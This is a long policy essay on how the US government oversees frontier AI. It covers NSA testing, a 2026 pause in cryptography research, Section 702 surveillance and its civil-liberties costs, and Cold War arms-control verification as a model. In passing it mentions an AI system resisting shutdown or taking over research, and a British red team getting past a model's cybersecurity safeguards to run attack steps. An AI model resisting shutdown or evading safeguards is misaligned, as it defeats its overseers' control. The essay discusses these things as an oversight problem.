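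Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed an order that did not authorize such approval. The approval and the order are legally consistent because the department relied on export controls, not the order. But other developers could see that a company might lose its main product for almost three weeks if officials became alarmed after a release, which gave developers a good reason to show officials their models beforehand.

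### Testing under an unpublished framework

In August a White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, but wouldn't say what was in it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and although the framework isn't, the official told reporters that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework in September.

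The NSA wants access to more AI models than the order covers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the agency wanted to see every model, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) predicted in June that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) was describing it as a licensing system in practice. Conner's open questions include which models it covers and whether a company that joins can still share its models with foreign governments. That month, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory standards and independent testing,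 according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name reflects the president's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The article also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. A few days earlier, Trump had said that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

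Clayton had run the intelligence agencies only since August. He had previously been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). His experience regulating companies may be more useful in the new job than a career in spying would have been. But Trump asked the task force to keep America in the lead and to protect the public's interests. If the leading American company were also the most reckless, protecting the public would require Clayton to slow down the project that was keeping America ahead.

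### The pause in cryptography research

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes new attacks on two encryption methods, including HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. By then, VandeHei (2026) reports in Axios in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected in the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption in everyday use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that the administration asked them to pause, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. He names no sources for this and says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

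The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's request.

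In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were also restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

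Reuters gave a different picture a day later. In the version that Geo News carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Google's work had come to a standstill in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also said that the NSA was considering several permanent rules:

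- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results. His remarks don't confirm the details of the pause.

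VandeHei claimed more broadly that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" in what resembled a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources. The June action against Fable 5 may be one of these cases, but there is no public evidence of the others.

If the sources are right, the pause is the clearest example so far of a government stopping a line of AI research at home. The government only had to ask, and three competitors complied. That is encouraging for anyone who wants the United States to be able to halt an intelligence recursion. But companies had less to lose by pausing their work on encryption than they would by pausing the research that produces their next models. The pause may also have done damage. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison overstates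 the damage, because the 90 days refer to AI in general and the pause applied only to cryptography.

### Oversight by a customer that can punish

The government buys AI from the companies it oversees. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that wants such contracts may hesitate to refuse the NSA an early look at a model, even if nobody mentions the contracts.

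Anthropic had already asked for assurances that the government would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute led the administration to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and bar it from selling to the government, as Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* recounts. Congress created that label for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying.

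The courts have split over the designation, which the government made under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found one version unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's version by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

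That argument could apply to any AI company that updates its models after selling them. It also fits badly with what happened in June, when the government wanted Anthropic to change Fable 5's safeguards and the company could do so only because it still controlled the model.

None of this proves that companies cooperate out of fear. Anthropic helped with the framework while it was fighting the designation in court, and it has said for years that governments should test powerful models. When the export controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, as well as a team of its staff and significant computing power for testing. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work. It is impossible to tell how much Anthropic would have offered if its models had never gone offline, and the same uncertainty may apply to what other companies volunteer.

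### Whether a spy agency should do this work

The NSA's best qualification for overseeing AI companies is its skill. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. This is convincing for code-breaking, because an agency that knows the secret attacks on encryption can better judge a new one. The NSA has no comparable advantage in judging whether an AI system resists shutdown or has taken over a company's research.

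Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data, and an agency that spies on foreign laboratories can compare American models with what it knows of foreign ones. Officials also need to keep the details of an encryption flaw secret until people have had time to replace the weak system. But none of this requires hiding the framework itself, including its rules for who gets access and what happens when a company disagrees.

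The NSA can also act quickly. The three companies apparently stopped within months of reporting the summer's cryptography discoveries, while Congress would probably have needed years to pass a law covering them.

Without published standards, though, a company can't know in advance what will get its model delayed, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat a company they are suing or buying from like any other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept important AI decisions entirely on trust in institutions. Mistakes are also harder to correct without an appeal. In June, Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, but there was no neutral reviewer to check this before Anthropic's customers lost access.

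The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The Washington Post reported that the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only in early 2017, after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. Criminals and governments soon had the tool, and the WannaCry attackers used it in May 2017, disrupting British hospitals. A rule giving the NSA the first look at every AI code-breaking result would tempt it to keep much more serious flaws secret in the same way.

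In December, however, the agency urged everyone to move quickly to encryption without the newly found weaknesses, even though this will make its own eavesdropping harder. VandeHei writes that it issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected. Still, a legal deadline for disclosure would be a better safeguard than the agency's good behavior in one case. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Geo News, thinks the proposed restrictions would fail anyway because foreign companies would do the same research.

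The secrecy also creates a problem for deterrence between states. If the NSA persuades an American laboratory to stop dangerous work, the president will know, but Beijing won't. Chinese officials who heard about the cryptography pause could reasonably suspect that the NSA had moved the research in-house.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to create the powers that officials have so far improvised. He opposes a general pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier laboratories. Evaluators would work inside the laboratories, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, and the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

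The waiting period addresses intelligence recursion, which the June order leaves out. It would give evaluators time to study a model before that model started designing its successor. But the 90-day wait is about as long as the American lead by some recent estimates, so a president might be tempted to waive it if China had no similar rule.

Amodei's plan would give the government more power over his own company than the June order does. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it objected to the lack of rules rather than the power itself. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large laboratories could afford assessments that a small competitor might not. Congress could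 reduce that problem by applying the law only to the most capable models, though whoever set the threshold would have considerable influence.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An auditor with no hacking operations of its own would avoid the NSA's conflict of interest, but would probably need the agency's help with classified threats. A law could also let companies appeal to a court, and foreign governments could at least read it.

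### Britain and China

Britain gives most of this work to the AI Security Institute, a civilian body within the science ministry. It tests models by agreement with the companies and can't stop a release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the head of the institute's red team, Xander Davies, announced that his colleagues had partly broken the model's cybersecurity safeguards within a few hours of access. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A civilian agency can therefore acquire much of the skill that supporters of the NSA's role emphasize, and can tell the public what it finds.

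British spies still take part through GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, which runs the country's National Cyber Security Centre and has the same conflict between exploiting flaws and fixing them. In June the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Britain's system also depends on American cooperation. The ban on foreign access to Fable 5 would have covered the institute's British staff, and Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments directly affects them.

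China's government has more power over its companies. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the Ministry of State Security investigates leaks and foreign spying. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Alibaba and Tencent operate under significant government oversight. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

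Beijing could probably order a laboratory to stop dangerous work more easily than Washington could, but it might not know that it needed to. China's internet regulator, which is separate from the security ministry, reviews AI services mainly for political content before companies offer them to the public. The review rules exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. A Chinese intelligence recursion could therefore begin outside the normal review, and American officials would need a source inside the company or the ministry to learn whether anyone in Beijing had noticed.

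## The cost to civil liberties

A government that relied on spying to police AI would have to watch many people who had done nothing wrong. Its agencies would read the messages of engineers, and of the professors who write papers with them, to learn whether a laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion. They might examine cloud customers, because a secret project could rent chips under another company's name. Ordinary users' questions to chatbots pass through the same data centers. Foreign-born scientists would probably get the closest attention. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China.

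### What American law allows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a secret court to oversee spying inside the United States. To wiretap someone there for intelligence, the government must normally show the court probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. For citizens and permanent residents, this generally means possible involvement in crimes such as espionage or terrorism. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 606 targets of such orders in 2025, including 49 Americans.

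These rules would make it hard to police American laboratories by wiretap. An engineer running a reckless experiment for an American company isn't a foreign agent and may not be committing a crime, so a judge would have no grounds to approve surveillance. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused to exempt domestic security cases from the warrant requirement. Agencies could still recruit informants or buy personal data from brokers.

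Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help. The court approves general topics and procedures each year but not individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025. AI is not one of the four approved topics, but one of them, "foreign governments and related entities," would probably cover a Chinese laboratory with close ties to the state.

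Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress had passed two short extensions in April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take up a three-year House renewal that had no warrant requirement. Surveillance continues because existing court orders remain in force after the law expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the orders run until March 17, 2027. Some supporters hope to revive the law this year through the annual defense bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702".

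Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most American spying outside the country. Under it, agencies can target foreigners without a court's approval and can sometimes collect communications in bulk. If Section 702 is not renewed, the government will generally need an order for each target it monitors inside the United States, but it could move some of the collection overseas. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft a new executive order to fill the gap.

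The lapse could therefore leave some Americans with less protection. The same part of FISA required a court order to target an American abroad. Without that requirement, an American engineer working in London would be protected mainly by the executive order's rule that the attorney general must find probable cause.

### How watching a foreign laboratory sweeps in Americans

Suppose the NSA wants to know whether a laboratory in Shanghai has automated its research. Under Section 702 the surveillance could reach a professor in Michigan as follows:

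1. An analyst selects the email address of the laboratory's research director and records why the director is probably a foreigner abroad with useful information.
2. The NSA gives the address to an American email provider, which must hand over every message to or from it. Some are from the professor, who is organizing a conference with the director.
3. The NSA also scans internet traffic entering and leaving the country for the address. Its filters are supposed to remove messages between Americans but miss some.
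4. The NSA may share the unreviewed messages with the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. The agencies can generally keep them for at least five years.
5. An FBI agent searches the stored messages for the professor's name. The agent needs a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, but no warrant.

The government calls the collection of the professor's messages "incidental". It may not target the director as a pretext for reading those messages, but it may later search the data it has collected for information about the professor if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. ODNI argues that such a search collects nothing new and can clear an innocent person. The FISA court accepts these searches, but Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 supported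 the argument that they require a warrant or a recognized exception.

Congress made data centers easier to use for this surveillance in 2024. The FISA court had ruled that a certain kind of company, reportedly a cloud data center, did not have to assist, so Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, except a few, such as hotels and restaurants. Elizabeth Goitein, a critic of the program at New York University's Brennan Center, told the Senate that commercial landlords now qualify (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026). A landlord can't pick out one tenant's messages, so it might have to give the NSA direct access to the equipment and trust the agency to take only what the law allows.

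The Biden administration promised to use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court case, but that promise doesn't bind its successors. The new definition could cover a firm that rents out or maintains racks of AI chips. The government still couldn't target anyone but foreigners, though their data may be stored on the same machines as an American start-up's.

### China's duty to assist

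China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Officials could ask an AI company in Beijing for its customers' data, or a scientist for an account of a conference abroad.

A company that objected to a demand under Article 7 would have little chance of stopping the agencies, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and the constitution allows the state to inspect private correspondence for state security. Some lawyers still warn against reading the article as an unlimited power, since it requires cooperation "in accordance with law" and the next article requires agencies to respect individual rights.

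American companies also have to assist in secret, but they can go to court. According to the Brennan Center, Yahoo refused an order in 2008, when the law that preceded Section 702 had lapsed, and lost in court. Both governments give foreigners much less protection. A Chinese engineer has about as much reason to fear collection by the NSA as an American engineer has to fear collection by China's Ministry of State Security.

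### Misuse of Section 702 searches

The FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021 in databases that included Section 702 material. In March 2022 the government told the FISA court about more than 278,000 improper searches. Goitein lists many searches that agents ran without good reason. Agents made 141 searches for people who had protested the killing of George Floyd. They also searched for 19,000 donors to a political campaign and for a state judge who had reported alleged civil rights violations by a police chief. One agent looked up a person who had invited the agent to speak at their company, an uncomfortable precedent for AI laboratories that work with the government.

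The FBI then changed its systems so that agents had to ask for Section 702 data instead of getting it automatically. Reported searches for Americans fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts compliance with the rules at 98.9 percent. If that rate applies to the 2025 searches, about 80 broke the rules.

The improvement is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is. The Brennan Center (2026) points out that FBI agents used a search tool that kept no proper record of searches for Americans, and that in March 2026 the court reportedly found a second such tool. The compliance rate covers only searches that someone could review. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI also had to get a court order before reading the results of searches in certain criminal cases. This requirement applied at least 100 times, but the FBI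 never obtained an order.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to fight Chinese economic espionage. It came to include cases against many academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funders. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with 148 defendants, 88 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because others were abroad or still awaiting trial.

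Two of the academic cases failed. The FBI followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years, but a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prejudice influenced decisions, but agreed that the program created a harmful perception of bias.

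In a 2023 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yu Xie and colleagues studied the effect on scientists by surveying 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for the whole group.

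Ruixue Jia and colleagues used a stronger design to study a parallel effort by the National Institutes of Health, which began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. They used publication records from 2010 to 2021 for more than 113,000 American scientists. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact. The comparison makes a general slump in science an unlikely explanation, but it can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the pandemic or worsening relations with China.

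The conviction of the former Google engineer Leon Ding showed that the threat of theft is real. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the June 2026 hearing covered by Magnier that China uses academic collaboration as well as hackers and spies. But broad suspicion can help China too. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen because they suspected him of being a communist, and in 1955 they let him go to China, where he led the missile program.

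### Self-censorship

People may change what they read or say if they think an agency is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. Views fell suddenly, by 20 to 30 percent depending on the measure. The timing suggests that surveillance was the cause, but Penney couldn't ask readers why they stayed away.

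In an experiment with 255 people, published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants of government monitoring, then showed every participant a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made people less willing to express views they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. When PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, 16 percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance.

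None of these studies looked at AI researchers. If the results apply to them, an engineer who suspects that an agency is reading the company's messages may stop writing down worries about a dangerous experiment. The agency and the engineer's managers would then lose some of their best evidence. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help only if employees were still willing to discuss the problem with each other first.

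### Secrecy over research

An agency that learns of a dangerous training method may want to stop people from publishing it. The United States has tried this in nuclear physics and cryptography.

Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together without access to classified material. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

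The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Thousands of these orders are in force, and some cover inventions made without public money. Inventors can seek compensation, but they may go to prison if they publish.

The closest precedent for AI began in 1977, when an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society that publishing research on encryption might violate arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford still spoke at a conference that October, and presented two students' papers himself so that the students wouldn't bear the legal risk. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after public protest. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to negotiation. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials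 recommended, with Davida dissenting, that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication.

The academics' work became the basis for secure online banking and shopping, so a successful ban would have done great harm. The voluntary system did much less, partly because researchers could refuse. The cryptography pause of 2026 also began with a request, but the laboratories that received it depend on the government for contracts and permission to release models.

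A "born secret" rule for AI would be harder to justify than the nuclear one. Bomb designs have few civilian uses, whereas a method that speeds up AI research may also improve medical software. Researchers elsewhere could discover the same method, and the rule would stop American academics from warning anyone about its dangers. A temporary delay in publishing a specific result would be easier to justify, especially if the government had to explain it to a judge.

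### Whether inspection would be less intrusive

Agreed inspection would also intrude deeply on companies. A resident inspector who interviewed staff and read AI agents' logs might see more of a laboratory's daily work than a spy with a few intercepted emails. The company would have consented to this, but an engineer who objected might have no choice except to resign.

| | Agreed inspection | Secret surveillance |
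|---|---|---|
| Who comes under scrutiny | Mainly people at declared sites | Targets and anyone who communicates with them |
| What they know beforehand | The rules and usually the inspectors' names | Usually nothing |
| How they can object | Through the company, a court or the treaty body | Rarely, unless prosecutors use the evidence against them |
| Who can correct a mistake | The company can show inspectors its records | The agency and its overseers |

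Inspection would therefore intrude more on AI staff and less on everyone else. It also has a workable legal model. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refused an inspection. The treaty lets the host country protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still determine whether the site complies.

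Objecting to secret surveillance is much harder. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't prove that the government had collected their messages. In 2025 prosecutors gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that they would use certain FISA evidence. A scientist who loses a visa or a grant because of an intercepted email may never learn why.

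### The case for secrecy, and possible safeguards

Inspection works badly against someone who is hiding. A developer with a secret project won't invite inspectors to it, and a developer that expects a visit can move its files in minutes. Secret surveillance can catch both. With a good lead, it can also be narrow, perhaps covering three people where an inspection system would cover a whole company. If missing one project could kill millions of people, reading some innocent people's mail may be justified. Surveillance under Section 702 is also clearly useful to the government. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

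This is a good argument for spying on foreign projects, and for secret warrants at home when there is evidence against particular people, but a poor one for broad surveillance. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI projects, an agency flagged 98 harmless projects and 16 dangerous ones. If each had 50 employees, the agency would investigate 4,900 people at harmless projects and 800 at dangerous ones. The 60 percent figure measures the value of the whole program and doesn't show how much the government would lose if it needed a warrant to search its data for Americans.

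A warrant requirement would have prevented most of the searches that Goitein describes, since giving money to a campaign is not probable cause. It would also protect the Michigan professor. The agencies reported about 15,100 search terms for Americans in 2025, or 41 a day, so the court would need more staff unless agents searched less. The version that the House rejected on a tied vote in 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, known signs of a cyberattack, and searches to which the person had consented. Under the last exception, an AI laboratory could agree in advance to let the FBI search foreign hackers' messages for its name, which is one of the best uses of warrantless searches.

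Requiring a warrant for searches would not limit what agencies collect. Congress would also have to narrow the definition of a service provider and apply the same search rules to data that agencies collect under Executive Order 12333 or buy from brokers. Otherwise officials could get the same messages from those sources without a warrant.

If agencies learn something while looking for dangerous AI, a law could forbid them to use it in unrelated tax, immigration or grant cases. Such purpose limits would matter to foreign-born scientists, who may fear an immigration officer more than a spy. The FISA court can sometimes enforce such limits. In February 2025 it rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the rules for Americans' information were too loose, and it approved the application in April after the government tightened them. Purpose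 limits would not stop investigators from targeting scientists because of their ancestry, so the government would also have to publish figures on whom it investigates and how the cases end.

Audits depend on good records, which the FBI lacked for its untracked search tools. Agencies would need systems that record every search automatically, and an outside reviewer with the power to suspend an agent's access. These safeguards would do little for people abroad. American rules give citizens of some friendly countries a way to complain about surveillance, but not Chinese citizens, and American courts are unlikely to hear a Chinese engineer's objection that the NSA has read their mail.

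## How spying and agreed inspection work together

Inspectors can miss a hidden project, and spies who find one can misread it. During the Cold War, the superpowers checked their first limits on nuclear missiles with their own intelligence, mainly from satellites. This is the best precedent for hoping that spying could replace inspection in AI. But the superpowers also signed treaties that made the satellites more useful, and the satellites couldn't damage the missiles they photographed.

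### From the U-2 to the 1972 treaties

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this as a spying scheme. A year later the CIA began flying U-2 planes over the Soviet Union without permission, at heights Soviet defenses couldn't then reach. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The American government said that a weather plane had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Eisenhower accepted responsibility but wouldn't apologize. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped.

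That August an American satellite sent back film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviets objected to satellites too, and in 1962 proposed a UN declaration against spying from space. But they launched their own photographic satellites the same year, and by late 1963 they had dropped the proposal. Satellites were easier to tolerate than planes because both sides had them and nobody could mistake one for a bomber.

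In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification and not to deliberately hide things from them. Neither text defined the term, but it covered photographic satellites. The agreements had protected these satellites for six years by the time the American government publicly admitted to having them in 1978.

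The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so neither side had to remove factory roofs to make the contents visible to satellites. Under an AI agreement with the same exemption, each side could use satellites to count a data center's cooling units but not its chips.

### What the treaties added

Before 1972, an American analyst could report how many missile silos the Soviets had, but had no agreed limit to compare the count with. That year's agreement froze the number of launchers, which made a new silo a violation. The negotiators limited launchers because satellite photographs showed silos but not how many warheads were inside.

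The treaties also set up a private commission where each side could ask about what it had seen. In 1973 the Americans asked about new silos of an unusual design. The Soviets answered that these were launch control posts, and the Americans eventually agreed. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos during construction work, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. Without the commission, either side might have taken what it saw as evidence of cheating.

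The process could take years. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country. The Soviets insisted it was for tracking satellites. They let American congressmen visit in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and then tore the radar down. An AI project could be finished long before a dispute like that ended.

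Later treaties made spying by satellite easier. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display the missiles. The Soviets had six hours to do this and had to leave the missiles in the open until twelve hours after the request. The same treaty stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in each country, 15 years after an earlier agreement had protected spying.

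### Tips from spies to inspectors

The IAEA has no spies of its own, so it relies on governments for leads about secret sites. In 1992 its inspectors took samples in North Korea which suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board satellite pictures of waste sites that the North Koreans had tried to hide. The pictures showed where to look for what was missing from North Korea's account. North Korea refused to let the inspectors look there, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

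In 2005 American officials gave the IAEA documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. For years the agency couldn't give Iran copies of many of the documents because the governments that supplied them wanted to protect their sources, and this made it hard for the agency to demand a proper answer. By November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten countries as well as its own findings, and it reported that Iran had run an organized program of weapons-related work until late 2003.

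Israeli agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018, and in September Israel publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. When inspectors took samples there in 2019, they found uranium particles, even though the Iranians seemed to have emptied the building. Governments that distrusted Israel could trust the inspectors' finding more than Israel's accusation.

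Sabotage makes this cooperation harder. In September 2012 Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoon Abbasi, said that explosives had cut the power lines to the enrichment plant near Qom in August, and that IAEA inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the morning after. He suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. There is no public evidence of this, but a country under attack has good reason to worry that its attackers will see an inspector's notes. Under MAIM, an inspector at an AI laboratory would face the same suspicion every time a training run failed.

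A calculation shows why tips are worth this trouble. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI projects, an agency flagged 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones. Suppose inspectors recognize 90 percent of the dangerous projects they visit and wrongly accuse 1 percent of the harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the agency's.

| Approach | Sites visited | Dangerous projects identified | Harmless projects accused |
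|---|---|---|---|
| Spying alone | None | 16 of 20 | 98 |
| Inspectors choose 114 sites at random | 114 | About 2 of 20 | About 1 |
| Inspectors visit the 114 flagged sites | 114 | About 14 of 20 | About 1 |
| Inspectors visit every site | 1,000 | 18 of 20 | About 10 |

Tips make each visit about seven times as productive, and the visits clear nearly all the harmless projects that the agency suspected. Inspectors who followed only tips would never see the four dangerous projects that the agency missed, so they should also make some random visits. The figures apply only if every host lets inspectors in, which North Korea refused to do.

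### Inspectors as cover for spies

UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq after the 1991 war, borrowed most of its experts from governments. From 1996 it eavesdropped on Iraqi security forces, with help from several intelligence services, to learn how they were hiding things from inspectors. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American spies had also hidden their own equipment in the relay stations for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

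Much of what they could hear had little to do with banned weapons but was useful for choosing targets. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, they hit units that guarded Saddam Hussein. Iraq had long said that the inspectors were spies, and now it was partly right. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a body that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but wouldn't trade them information in return.

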